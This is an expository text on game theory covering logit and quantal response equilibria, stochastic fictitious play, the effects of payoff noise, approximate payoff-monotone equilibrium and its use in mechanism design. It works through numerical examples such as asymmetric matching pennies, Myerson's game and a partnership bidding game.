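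Exponential weighting applies the same formula to accumulated payoffs, and the gaps between those payoffs grow over time. Here the formula applies to current or average payoffs. If the payoff gap between two actions stays at 1 and η stays at 1, the player still chooses the worse action 26.9% of the time after a million rounds.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001), in *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, describe two ways to derive the rule. In one, random amounts add to the payoffs each time a player chooses, and the player, who alone sees them, takes the action with the highest total. Independent amounts from an extreme value distribution, a skewed bell curve, give exactly the logit probabilities. In the other, the player picks the probabilities *y*ᵢ directly but finds precision costly, and maximises

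Σ*y*ᵢ*F*ᵢ − ηΣ*y*ᵢ ln *y*ᵢ.

At the maximum, *F*ᵢ − η ln *y*ᵢ is the same for every action, which again gives the logit rule. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that for every smooth distribution of random shocks, some cost of precision produces the same choice probabilities, although some costs correspond to no distribution of shocks.

The logit rule behaves awkwardly when two actions are nearly the same. If the only two actions pay equally, each has probability one half. Adding an exact copy of one gives all three probability one third, so the action that was not copied is chosen less often. Gui and Taşkesen (2026), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, trace such "clone" effects to the assumption that the shocks to different actions are independent.

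### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, one player's mistakes change the other players' payoffs, which in turn changes the mistakes they make. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a profile in which each player's choice probabilities are the noisy response to the payoffs that everyone's probabilities produce. Every finite game has at least one QRE.

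In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, defecting pays 1 + *c* more than cooperating if the other player cooperates with probability *c*. If both players cooperate with that probability, a logit QRE with η = 1 has to satisfy

*c* = 1/(1 + *e*¹⁺ᶜ).

The solution is about 22.7%. With η = 0.25 it is 1.7%. Cooperation is strictly dominated, but it never dies out.

The logit rule is only one possible response. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replaced it with four axioms about how a player's choice probabilities depend on expected payoffs:

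- Interiority: every action has positive probability.
- Continuity: the probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.
- Responsiveness: if one action's payoff rises and the others stay fixed, its probability rises.
- Monotonicity: an action with a higher payoff has a higher probability.

Continuity and monotonicity together imply that actions with equal payoffs have equal probabilities. Play in a regular QRE, one whose response rules satisfy all four axioms, is therefore payoff-monotone, meaning that the choice frequencies have the same ranking as the expected payoffs.

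Random shocks to payoffs do not guarantee monotonicity. Suppose three actions pay 1, 2 and 3, and the shocks are normally distributed with variance 10 for the first action and 0.01 for the others. The first action then has the highest payoff after shocks about a quarter of the time, and the second almost never does, although its payoff before shocks is higher. Goeree and colleagues show that this cannot happen if exchanging the shocks between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Some such restriction is necessary, because Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that an unrestricted QRE can fit any behaviour in any game.

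Regular responses can also arise without shocks added to payoffs. Under a power rule, the odds depend on the *ratio* of two positive payoffs, so a choice between $1 and $2 is as noisy as one between $100 and $200. Under the logit rule with a fixed η, the choice between $100 and $200 would be almost free of mistakes. Goeree and colleagues report that the power rule fitted better in experiments whose stakes ranged from several dollars to several hundred.

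### An asymmetric matching pennies game

Take matching pennies and raise row's payoff from heads-heads from 1 to 9.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that row and column show heads. Heads pays row 12*q* − 2 more than tails, and pays column 2 − 4*p* more. In the Nash equilibrium both differences are zero, so *p* = 1/2 and *q* = 1/6. The larger prize changes column's equilibrium behaviour but not row's.

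A logit QRE has to satisfy

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = (12*q* − 2)/η and ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = (2 − 4*p*)/η.

Solving these numerically gives:

| Noise level η | Row shows heads | Column shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 75.9% | 26.2% |
| 0.25 | 59.7% | 17.5% |
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 16.8% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50.0% | 16.7% |

At the Nash equilibrium each player is indifferent between heads and tails, and an indifferent player who follows the logit rule shows heads half the time. Column shows tails more often than heads only if tails pays more, which requires row to show heads more than half the time. Row does that only if column shows heads more than a sixth of the time. At η = 1, each player's better action pays a little over 1 more than their worse one.

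Monotonicity alone restricts play in this game. If *q* were below 1/6, row would mostly show tails, column would then mostly show heads, and *q* would be above 1/2, a contradiction. Similar reasoning shows that every regular QRE has *p* of at least 1/2 and *q* between 1/6 and 1/2, a region that covers a sixth of all possible pairs. Goeree and colleagues also prove that row's probability of heads rises with the prize in every regular QRE, whereas in the Nash equilibrium it doesn't change with the prize.

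A QRE can be much further from Nash than this. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount, both receive the lower one, and the player who named it gets a bonus at the other's expense. In the Nash equilibrium, both name the minimum. For some values of the bonus, the logit QRE puts nearly all the probability at the top end of the range.

Estimating the noise level requires a lot of data. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, simulated 100 experiments, each with 50 plays of a similar asymmetric game in which 1/η was 1.5. The standard estimates of 1/η ranged from 0, which means choosing at random, to 5.2.

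### From random play to a differential equation

QRE describes a resting point, which players might reach through stochastic fictitious play, a process Fudenberg and Kreps introduced. Each round, random shocks change every player's payoffs, and each player best responds, given those shocks, to the past frequencies of the opponents' actions. To an observer who can't see the shocks, each player seems to choose at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly with those frequencies.

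Stochastic approximation is the standard method for analysing such a process. It replaces the random sequence with a differential equation, as follows.

1. Let *z* be the players' past frequencies after *t* rounds. One more round changes them by (the new choices − *z*)/(*t* + 1).
2. Given *z*, the expected value of the new choices is the noisy best response *b*(*z*). The expected change is therefore [*b*(*z*) − *z*]/(*t* + 1).
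3. The rest of the change is luck, which averages out to zero. All the luck from round *t* onwards adds up to a shift in a frequency with a standard deviation of at most about 1/(2√*t*), or 0.005 at round 10,000. The step sizes 1/*t* add up to infinity, so the expected changes can still carry play any distance.
4. Measure time with a clock that advances by 1/*t* in round *t*, so that it reads roughly ln *t*. On this clock, late play stays close to a solution of *ẋ* = *b*(*x*) − *x* over any fixed stretch of time.

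The equation is a smoothed best-response dynamic, and its rest points are the QRE for the given distribution of shocks. Knowing where its solutions end up is not enough to prove that play converges. Suppose motion on a circle is clockwise except at one rest point. Every solution converges to that point, but occasional tiny pushes past it would keep play going around forever. Benaïm and Hirsch (1999) showed in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games* that the random process can settle only among states to which solutions of the equation return with the help of arbitrarily small, isolated pushes. A convergence proof has to show that the only such states are rest points.

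### Where stochastic fictitious play converges

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved convergence in four classes of games. In two-player zero-sum games, and in symmetric games with an evolutionarily stable state that uses every action, play converges with probability one to the only rest point. In potential games, play approaches a connected set of rest points if the shocks are smooth enough. Outside borderline cases, it converges to a single stable rest point, which is a local maximum of the potential minus the cost of precision. In supermodular games, they did not rule out that play remains in an exceptional set of zero volume. Their 2001 paper rules this out for symmetric games with two or three actions.

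The zero-sum proof relies on the penalty for precision. It adds up how much each player could gain by switching to the noisy best response, with that penalty included. This total falls along every solution until play is at rest, much as the duality gap does under the ordinary best-response dynamic.

In these results, current play converges along with the time average because the choice probabilities depend continuously on the record of past play. This meets Fudenberg and Kreps's criterion for learning a mixed equilibrium, which ordinary fictitious play cannot meet. In standard matching pennies with logit noise, small deviations from one half rotate and shrink by a factor of *e* per unit of clock time. A tenfold increase in the number of rounds therefore cuts them to a tenth, apart from random fluctuations. Benaïm and Hirsch proved that play in games with two players and two actions each converges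 with probability one whenever the number of rest points is finite or countable. If the players' shocks are also independent, the joint frequencies converge to those of independent play.

Noise doesn't make play converge in every game. In Jordan's three-player game, Benaïm and Hirsch found that play almost surely fails to converge over a broad range of payoffs unless the noise is large. With logit shocks and all non-zero payoffs equal to 1, each player's deviation near the equilibrium shrinks at rate 1 but also responds to the next player's deviation with strength 1/(2η). The resulting oscillation grows at rate 1/(4η) − 1, so the equilibrium is unstable if η is below 0.25. At η = 0.25, a player facing a payoff gap of 1 makes the better choice 98.2% of the time. Hofbauer and Sandholm note that stochastic fictitious play can also fail to converge in Shapley's game.

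The same differential equation describes a large population in which people occasionally revise their actions after a random shock to payoffs. In this setting, the equation governs the current share of people playing each action instead of a time average, and the steps don't shrink. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that a finite population of this kind never settles permanently in one state. It has a single long-run distribution of states, so it keeps returning to every state, though it may visit some rarely.

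None of these limits has to be a Nash equilibrium. In the asymmetric game above, stochastic fictitious play with logit shocks and η = 1 converges to 75.9% and 26.2%, not to the equilibrium values of 50% and 16.7%. Hofbauer and Sandholm's 2001 paper shows that if the shocks shrink towards zero and the corresponding rest points converge, their limit is a Nash equilibrium. The order matters, because play must settle with the noise fixed before the noise is reduced. Not every Nash equilibrium is such a limit, as the next section explains.

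### Shocks to payoffs

Random shocks can also affect the payoffs themselves, as when bad weather harms everyone who planted the same crop. Because everyone using an action shares such a shock, it doesn't average out in a large population, unlike the separate individual shocks in the logit model, which average out and leave choice frequencies steady.

Hofbauer and Imhof (2009), in *Time Averages, Recurrence and Transience in the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, studied a population in which the number of people using action *i* grows at rate *F*ᵢ plus random noise with variance σᵢ² per unit of time. Noise of this kind slows long-run growth. A group that grows by 20% and then shrinks by 20% ends up 4% smaller, although its average growth rate was zero. In continuous time the loss is half the variance, so the log ratio of two actions' shares changes at an average rate of

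(*F*ᵢ − σᵢ²/2) − (*F*ⱼ − σⱼ²/2).

The averaging argument from the replicator dynamic then applies to a modified game, in which each action's payoff is lower by half its variance. If the time average of play converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium of the modified game.

Suppose two people from one population each earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Without shocks, half the population uses each action in the mixed equilibrium. If the shock variances are 0.6 for the first action and 0.2 for the second, the modified payoffs are equal when 40% use the first action, and the time average of this share converges to 40%. Against that average, the first action has an expected payoff of 0.6 and the second 0.4. An observer who knew only the original payoffs would think that people were persistently neglecting the better action.

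Equal variances leave the equilibrium at one half but change how often people with different actions meet. When both variances equal 1, Hofbauer and Imhof's formula implies that such meetings make up only a third of matches instead of half, because the population spends much of its time with nearly everyone playing the same action. Current play never converges to a mixed state in their model.

The modification depends on what *F*ᵢ measures. In this model, *F*ᵢ is the average growth rate. If *F*ᵢ is instead the average rate of change of the *logarithm* of the group's size, as in the Stratonovich form of the noise, it already includes the loss and the original game's equilibria apply.

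Noise in what players *observe* has a different effect again. In *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014) studied players who add up noisy payoff observations and respond smoothly to the totals, as under exponential weighting. The noise enters the totals directly, so no half-variance term appears in the log ratio. If one action pays 0.1 more than another and the noise in the difference has variance 1 per unit of time, then at time 100 the better action's expected lead and the standard deviation of the noise are both 10. At time 10,000 the expected lead is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 100. Strictly dominated actions therefore vanish and strict equilibria attract nearby play with high probability, however large the noise. If players also give accumulated payoffs less weight over time at a suitable rate,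 time averages of play converge to Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action.

### Two axioms that leave only Nash and logit

*Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to single out the logit rule among the many noisy responses. It studies theories that assign at least one predicted profile to every finite game and satisfy two main axioms.

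Expectation-monotonicity requires a player to use an action at least as often as any action with a strictly lower expected payoff. Actions with equal expected payoffs may have different probabilities, so a Nash equilibrium satisfies the axiom even when it is not payoff-monotone.

Narrow bracketing applies when players face two unrelated games at once and receive the sum of the payoffs. If a theory allows one profile in the first game and another in the second, it must also allow players to follow both, choosing independently in each game. The theory may also allow other behaviour in the combined game.

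If the theory also treats all players alike, its predictions are either all Nash equilibria or all logit QREs with the same noise level for all players and games. The theory may select among these equilibria, but only in ways that satisfy narrow bracketing. For example, keeping only the Nash equilibria with the highest total payoff satisfies narrow bracketing, but it is violated by discarding every Nash equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another.

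The proof starts with a player who chooses between receiving 1 and receiving 0. Suppose the player never takes 0, but the theory lets someone in another game use an action that pays 0.1 less than an alternative. In a larger game that combines 11 copies of that game with the simple choice, using the better action in every copy and taking 0 yields 0.1 more in total than using the worse action in every copy and taking 1. Yet only the second combination has positive probability, which violates expectation-monotonicity. Players therefore never use an inferior action, so play is a Nash equilibrium.

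Now suppose the player sometimes takes 0, say with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of 1. Over two such choices, taking 1 twice pays 2 more than taking 0 twice, and the odds in its favour are 9 to 1. Comparing many copies of different games shows that a payoff gap of 2 must produce these odds in every game. Adding payoff gaps therefore always multiplies odds, and only the exponential function of the logit rule has this property. Normally distributed shocks, for example, do not. If the difference between two shocks has a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 1 gives odds of 5.3 to 1, but a gap of 2 gives 43 to 1 instead of 28 to 1.

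The theorem restricts theories that cover all games at once, so it implies little about the frequencies in any single experiment. It does not show that people satisfy the axioms or that learning leads to either kind of equilibrium. If the observed frequencies fit neither Nash nor logit, at least one assumption is wrong, but the mismatch does not identify which. Risk aversion alone could produce such frequencies, because the payoffs are amounts of money and expectation-monotonicity ranks actions only by their average payoffs. Differences between players alone could also produce them. Sandomirskiy and colleagues show that without equal treatment each player can have a separate noise level. In the asymmetric matching pennies game, separate noise levels can produce every pair of probabilities strictly inside the region that monotonicity allows.

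## Which Nash equilibria payoff-monotone play can approach

A payoff-monotone dynamic restricts how play changes, but an observer can check from choice frequencies alone whether people use better-paid actions more often. Some Nash equilibria lie well away from all frequencies with this property, so play that always has it cannot come close to those equilibria, whatever process produces the play.

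### Payoff-monotone play and its limits

An action's payoff here is what it earns on average against the other players' choice frequencies. Play is payoff-monotone if each player's actions have the same ranking by frequency as by payoff, including ties. Play is weakly payoff-monotone if each player uses action *a* more often than action *b* only when *a* pays more. Actions with different payoffs may then have equal frequencies, but actions with equal payoffs must still have equal frequencies. Uniformly random play is weakly payoff-monotone in every game. So is every strict equilibrium, because each player's best response pays more than the other actions, which all have frequency zero.

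Both conditions apply to the ranking of actions' frequencies, whereas payoff monotonicity of a dynamic applies to the ranking of their growth rates. Under such a dynamic, an action that has just become the best has the highest growth rate but may still be rare, in which case play is not payoff-monotone.

Many mixed equilibria are not payoff-monotone either. In the asymmetric matching pennies game from the previous section, column is indifferent at the equilibrium but shows heads only a sixth of the time. Payoff-monotone play can still get arbitrarily close to that equilibrium, because every logit QRE is payoff-monotone and the logit QREs approach the equilibrium as the noise shrinks. Velez and Brown therefore define an approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium (APME) as a Nash equilibrium that is the limit of a sequence of payoff-monotone profiles. They called it "empirical equilibrium" until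 2026. Every finite game has at least one APME, since some sequence of logit QREs with shrinking noise always converges to a Nash equilibrium.

The definition would give the same set if it used weakly payoff-monotone profiles. Given weakly payoff-monotone play, we can have every player follow the logit rule in a small fraction of rounds, responding to the payoffs of the resulting mixture. If two actions were equally frequent before, the logit rounds now order their frequencies by payoff. If one action was more frequent than the other, it also had a higher payoff, and a small enough change preserves both the frequency and payoff rankings. The new play is therefore payoff-monotone, and it can be as close to the original as we like.

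Therefore, if play is payoff-monotone and close enough to a Nash equilibrium, it is close to an APME. Otherwise some sequence of payoff-monotone profiles would converge to a Nash equilibrium that is not an APME, which contradicts the definition. How close play must be to the Nash equilibrium depends on the game.

This argument does not explain why play would come close to mutual best responses. Velez and Brown offer a static and a dynamic reading. In the static reading, a researcher who believes that play is always monotone must give up that belief after observing an equilibrium that is not an APME. In the dynamic reading, an unmodelled process moves play through monotone states to a Nash equilibrium. The players need not be trying to maximise. For example, two people who choose at random in ordinary matching pennies are best responding to each other.

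*Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions* (2019) points out that an equilibrium that is not an APME is implausible if play is monotone, but one that is an APME may still be irrelevant in practice.

### Myerson's game

Roger Myerson used this game in 1978 to show that some Nash equilibria are hard to believe:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **a2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose row chooses a1 or a2, column chooses b1 or b2, and both players get 1 at a1–b1 and 0 otherwise. Both a1–b1 and a2–b2 are Nash equilibria, since at a2–b2 neither player can gain by switching alone. Row's expected payoff from a1 equals the probability that column plays b1, while a2 always gives 0. Since a1 never does worse than a2, row plays a1 at least half the time in weakly payoff-monotone play. By the same argument, column plays b1 at least half the time. Such play can therefore approach a1–b1 but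 not a2–b2.

An APME may still involve weakly dominated actions. In the earlier two-by-two game where the weakly dominated action a2 survived under the replicator dynamic, every equilibrium in which the row player uses a2 at most half the time is an APME.

### When losses make a second equilibrium plausible

A three-by-three extension of Myerson's game adds a bad action for each player. The parameters *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive:

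| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −7 − *c*₁, −7 − *c*₂ |
| **a2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| **a3** | −7 − *c*₁, −7 − *c*₂ | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

The equilibria are a1–b1, a2–b2 and a3–b3. Since a2 weakly dominates a3, the row player never uses a3 more often than a2 in weakly payoff-monotone play, so a3–b3 is not an APME. The strict equilibrium a1–b1 is always an APME.

Whether a2–b2 is an APME depends on *c*₁ and *c*₂. Row's payoff advantage from a1 over a2 is

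(probability of b1) − *c*₁ × (probability of b3).

When play is near a2–b2, column's payoff is about 0 from b1 and about −7 from b3, so under monotone play column uses b1 at least as often as b3. If *c*₁ is at most 1, a1 then gives row at least as high a payoff as a2, and row must use a1 at least as often as a2. Play therefore cannot be near a2–b2. The same argument applies to column if *c*₂ is at most 1.

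The argument fails if both parameters exceed 1. For example, when both equal 2 and each player uses the first action 0.15% of the time, the third 0.1% and the second otherwise, the payoffs are −0.0075 for a1, −0.007 for a2 and about −7.003 for a3. Actions with higher payoffs are therefore played more often. This remains true as the two small frequencies are scaled down together, which brings play as close to a2–b2 as we like. So a2–b2 is an APME exactly when both *c*₁ and *c*₂ are above 1.

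Velez and Brown expect the size of the possible loss to affect behaviour in a laboratory, but they do not expect an abrupt change at 1. If the payoffs are dollars and *c*₁ is 100,000, row has good reason to avoid a1 unless column plays b1 more than 100,000 times as often as b3.

### A partnership game

In this game, two partners divide a pie worth 40. Each bids 10, 15 or 20. The higher bidder receives the pie and pays the bid to the other, with ties going to the player called Top Dog. If the other player, Underdog, receives the pie, it shrinks to 20. Underdog's bids are in the rows:

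| | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 10, 30 | 15, 25 | 20, 20 |
| **15** | 5, 15 | 15, 25 | 20, 20 |
| **20** | 0, 20 | 0, 20 | 20, 20 |

For Underdog, bidding 10 weakly dominates bidding 15, and bidding 15 weakly dominates bidding 20. Both players bidding 10 is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both bidding 20. In a third group of equilibria, Top Dog bids 15, and Underdog bids 15 with probability *r* ≥ 1/3 and 10 otherwise. If *r* were lower, Top Dog would prefer to bid 10, because that yields 30 − 15*r* and bidding 15 yields only 25.

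In monotone play, Underdog bids 10 at least as often as 15, and 15 at least as often as 20. Underdog therefore bids 20 at most a third of the time, so 15 gives Top Dog a higher payoff than 20, and play cannot approach the equilibrium where both bid 20. In the third group, monotonicity limits *r* to at most 1/2. All equilibria with *r* between 1/3 and 1/2 are APMEs. For instance, when *r* = 0.4, if Top Dog occasionally bids 10, then 10 gives Underdog a slightly higher payoff than 15, which is consistent with Underdog bidding 10 more often than 15.

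Underdog earns 15 in these equilibria but only 10 when both bid 10. Velez and Brown argue that this gives Underdog a sensible motive for a weakly dominated bid, because the risk of facing a bid of 15 stops Top Dog from bidding 10. They report that play in some experimental sessions with an equivalent game was consistent with an equilibrium of this kind.

### Undominated, perfect and proper equilibria

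An undominated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player uses a weakly dominated action. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium is the limit of play in which every action has positive probability, but the probability of any action that is not a best response goes to zero. Myerson's proper equilibrium also requires the probability of a worse action to become a vanishing fraction of the probability of any better one.

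| Game | Undominated | Perfect | Proper | APME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson's game | a1–b1 | a1–b1 | a1–b1 | a1–b1 |
| Extension, *c*₁ or *c*₂ at most 1 | a1–b1, a2–b2 | a1–b1, a2–b2 | a1–b1 | a1–b1 |
| Extension, both above 1 | a1–b1, a2–b2 | a1–b1, a2–b2 | a1–b1 | a1–b1, a2–b2 |
| Partnership game | Both bid 10 | Both bid 10 | Both bid 10 | Both bid 10, or Top Dog bids 15 and *r* is 1/3 to 1/2 |
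| All payoffs zero | Every profile | Every profile | Every profile | Uniform play only |

In the extension, a2–b2 is perfect even when *c*₁ and *c*₂ are 0.01, because perfection allows column to choose the disastrous b3 a thousand times as often as the nearly harmless b1. Monotone play does not allow this. However large the losses, a2–b2 is never proper, because properness requires the ratio of b1 to b3 to grow without limit. The ratio therefore eventually exceeds *c*₁, and a1 becomes the better action. Under monotone play, the ratio can stay at 1.5, for example.

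Velez and Brown at first believed that every proper equilibrium was an APME. Yuval Heller suggested a counterexample to them, the game in which all payoffs are zero. Every profile in this game is proper because proper equilibrium does not restrict how players choose between equally good actions, but payoff monotonicity requires them to play such actions equally often. Velez and Brown corrected the claim in *The Foundations of Empirical Equilibrium* (2023).

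### Noisy players who become precise

In any single game, play that uses every action is payoff-monotone exactly when it is a regular QRE for some choice of response rules. The axioms for regular QRE from the previous section therefore put no further restrictions on play within one game.

This alone doesn't show that an APME is the limit of increasingly precise choice, since a player who shows heads half the time in matching pennies might be best responding perfectly or choosing completely at random. Velez and Brown prove that every APME is a limit of regular QREs whose response rules approach exact maximisation, meaning that, whatever the payoffs, convergent QREs under those rules can only lead to Nash equilibria.

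The proof uses control costs. A player picks probabilities *y*ᵢ to maximise

Σ*y*ᵢ*F*ᵢ − Σ*c*(*y*ᵢ),

where *c* is a smooth, decreasing, strictly convex cost that becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. At the maximum,

*F*ᵢ − *F*ⱼ = *c*′(*y*ᵢ) − *c*′(*y*ⱼ).

Convexity means that the slope *c*′ rises with probability, so a better action has a higher probability. Conversely, a suitable cost function can produce any payoff-monotone frequencies that are all positive. Suppose three actions have payoffs of 0, 1 and 3, and a player uses them 10%, 40% and 50% of the time. Let *c*′ be −3.1 at 10%, −2.1 at 40% and −0.1 at 50%. These slopes differ by exactly as much as the payoffs do, and straight lines can connect the three values of *c*′. Below 10%, the slope has to fall steeply enough to make the cost infinite at probability zero.

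Near a Nash equilibrium, the actions that players use with substantial probability have almost equal payoffs, so the cost function can be nearly flat at those probabilities. It has to be steep only at probabilities near zero. The cost of any fixed positive probability can therefore shrink to zero as play approaches the equilibrium.

### What additive noise cannot produce

Models that add exchangeable random shocks to payoffs cannot produce the frequencies in the example above. Shocks are exchangeable if swapping them between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

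Imagine a die whose six faces show the six ways to assign shocks of 0, *x* and *y* to the three actions, with 0 < *x* < *y*. The middle action pays 1 before shocks, and the others pay 0 and 3. It can only come out best in three cases:

- The worst action gets *x*, the middle one *y* and the best one 0.
- The worst gets 0, the middle *y* and the best *x*. This works only if *y* exceeds *x* by more than 2.
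- The worst gets *y*, the middle *x* and the best 0. This works only if *y* exceeds *x* by less than 1.

The last two cases cannot both hold for the same *x* and *y*, so the middle action wins on at most two of the six faces. Exchangeable shocks amount to rolling dice of this kind with different values, so the player chooses the middle action at most a third of the time, not 40%. The same limit applies whenever the gap between the top two payoffs is larger than the one between the bottom two.

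Some APMEs are therefore out of reach for these models. Let row's payoffs be

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 5 | 1 |
| **a2** | 5 | 2 |
| **a3** | 5 | 4 |

and let b1 be strictly dominant for column. Row's frequencies of 10%, 40% and 50%, with column always choosing b1, form an APME, because any small probability of b2 ranks row's actions in the right order. But it also makes the gap between a3 and a2 twice the gap between a2 and a1, so a2's frequency under exchangeable shocks is at most a third. If b2 has probability zero, all three actions tie and each has a frequency of a third. Velez and Brown prove a similar result for all additive noise whose responses are always weakly payoff-monotone, whether or not the shocks are exchangeable or small. They construct a suitable game whenever some player has at least three actions.

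Models with additive noise and no monotonicity requirement have the opposite problem of excluding no Nash equilibrium, because suitably chosen small shocks can approximate every one. Velez and Brown also warn experimenters who fit the logit model that subjects may move towards best responses without any fall in the estimated noise level, because the model cannot describe the path they take.

### Monotone dynamics do not guarantee monotone play

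Payoff-monotone play requires the more common of two actions to be the one that currently earns more. The replicator dynamic may not meet this requirement because its relative shares depend on accumulated payoffs, so from a uniform start the more common action is the one that has earned more so far.

Most of a population can keep playing an action after another action has become better. In the asymmetric matching pennies game, suppose half of each population starts by playing heads. The row population moves towards heads and the column population towards tails. When column's share of heads falls below 1/6, tails becomes row's better action, but about 94% of the row population is then playing heads. Most of the row population keeps playing heads until column's share of heads has fallen to about 1.7%.

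Play can also converge to a Nash equilibrium that is not an APME. In the two-by-two game with the surviving dominated action, play that started at *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 0.5 ended with a probability of about 0.155 on a1, but an APME requires at least 0.5. If *y* starts at 0.5, play reaches an APME only if *x* starts at about 0.345 or more.

A uniform start doesn't guarantee an APME either, as a three-player example shows. Player 3 earns 1 from c1 and 0 from c2, whatever the others do. Player 2's payoffs depend only on player 3:

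| | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|
| **b1** | 2 | 2 |
| **b2** | 1 | 0 |
| **b3** | 0.9 | 1 |

Player 1 earns 10 if players 1 and 2 choose a1 and b2, or a2 and b3, and nothing otherwise. In every Nash equilibrium, players 2 and 3 choose b1 and c1, and player 1 may mix in any way. Near such an equilibrium, player 3 rarely chooses c2, so b2 pays more than b3. Under monotone play, player 2 then chooses b2 at least as often as b3, so a1 pays at least as much as a2. Player 1 therefore chooses a1 at least half the time in any APME.

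The replicator dynamic from a uniform start ends with a1 at about 23%. While c2 is still common, b3 has a higher payoff than b2 and becomes more common. After about 2.3 units of time, b2 has the higher payoff, but b3 stays more common until about time 7.6. By then b2 and b3 together have a share of less than 0.1%, so a1 can no longer make up the payoff it has missed.

*Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2019, revised November 2026) lists as an open question whether payoff-monotone learning converges to APMEs. These examples show that it can converge to a Nash equilibrium that is not an APME. It remains unclear which games and starting points lead to an APME.

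In stochastic fictitious play with persistent, exchangeable shocks, the rest points are payoff-monotone because choice probabilities depend on the payoffs of average play rather than on accumulated totals. Any Nash equilibrium that these rest points approach as the noise shrinks to zero is therefore an APME. In Myerson's game, the only possible such equilibrium is a1–b1.

### Objections

For almost all payoffs, every Nash equilibrium is an APME, meaning that games with exceptions have probability zero if we choose the payoffs at random. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that in almost every game, small payoff shocks of any kind lead to play near each equilibrium. In Myerson's game, for example, raising both payoffs at a2–b2 from 0 to 0.01 makes a2–b2 a strict equilibrium and therefore an APME.

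Velez and Brown reply that people do not choose games at random. Auctions, voting rules and school-choice systems create exact ties by design. For example, a losing bidder usually pays nothing, whatever the bid. The change may also be less abrupt than it looks. In the modified Myerson game, a2 is the better action only if b1 has a probability below about 1%, so monotone play that favours a2–b2 has to start very close to it.

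Another objection is that weak payoff monotonicity requires people to use equally good actions equally often, but they may prefer round numbers, respond to how an experimenter describes the options, or care about other people's earnings. Velez and Brown therefore consider a relaxed condition with a parameter *m* between 0 and 1. If one action pays at least as much as another, its frequency must be at least *m* times the other's. Setting *m* = 1 gives weak payoff monotonicity, and *m* = 0 imposes no restriction.

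Most of the conclusions above change gradually with *m*:

- In Myerson's game, a2–b2 stays ruled out for every *m* above 0.
- In the three-by-three extension, the threshold for *c*₁ and *c*₂ falls from 1 to *m*.
- In the partnership game with *m* = 0.5, the upper limit on *r* rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The equilibrium where both bid 20 stays ruled out for every *m* above 0.
- In the game with the surviving dominated action, the limit of 0.155 becomes acceptable only if *m* is at most about 0.18.

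Duplicate actions cause a further difficulty, as they do for the logit rule. Suppose a planner offers a healthy meal under nine different labels and an unhealthy meal under one. In an APME, someone who is indifferent between the meals must choose all ten labels equally often, and so eats the healthy meal 90% of the time. With one label for each meal, the figure would be 50%. Velez and Brown present extra labels as a tool for the planner, but it is doubtful whether an indifferent person would respond this way.

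### Mechanisms that work in every APME

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports into an outcome, such as who receives an object and at what price. In a strategy-proof mechanism, reporting one's true preferences is weakly dominant, but there may be other equilibria in which people lie and the outcome is wrong. Theorists often ignore these equilibria because they involve weakly dominated reports, but people in experiments persistently make such reports. In 2007, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato proposed secure implementation, a much stricter standard that requires the right outcome in *every* Nash equilibrium and that few mechanisms meet.

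Velez and Brown require the right outcome only in every APME. When telling the truth is weakly dominant, it never yields a lower payoff than another report, so in an APME everyone tells the truth with probability at least one divided by the number of possible reports. If a lie yields a lower payoff than the truth against some combination of truthful reports that its user considers possible, it also yields less on average, because that combination occurs with positive probability. Nobody therefore uses that lie in equilibrium. The only lies that remain yield the same payoff as the truth against all such combinations, and they do harm only if they change the outcome.

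A mechanism is bossy if someone can change the outcome without affecting their own payoff. Velez and Brown study mechanisms in which people report their preferences, and they model what people know about each other as a shared probability distribution over everyone's preferences. They prove that such a mechanism gives the right outcome in every APME, whatever that distribution is, if and only if it is strategy-proof and not bossy.

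In a simple house swap, for example, two owners each point to a house, and they trade if each points to the other's. If both prefer to trade, this is Myerson's game. Not trading is a Nash equilibrium, so the mechanism does not achieve secure implementation, but that equilibrium is not an APME. The general version, top trading cycles, produces the intended outcome in every APME, as does choosing the median of voters' preferred points.

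The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, is strategy-proof but bossy. Suppose two bidders know that they value the object at 3 and 2, and bids can be 1, 2 or 3. The second bidder expects to lose with a bid of either 1 or 2. In one APME the second bidder uses these two bids equally often, so the seller receives 1.5 on average, instead of the 2 it would receive if both bid their values.

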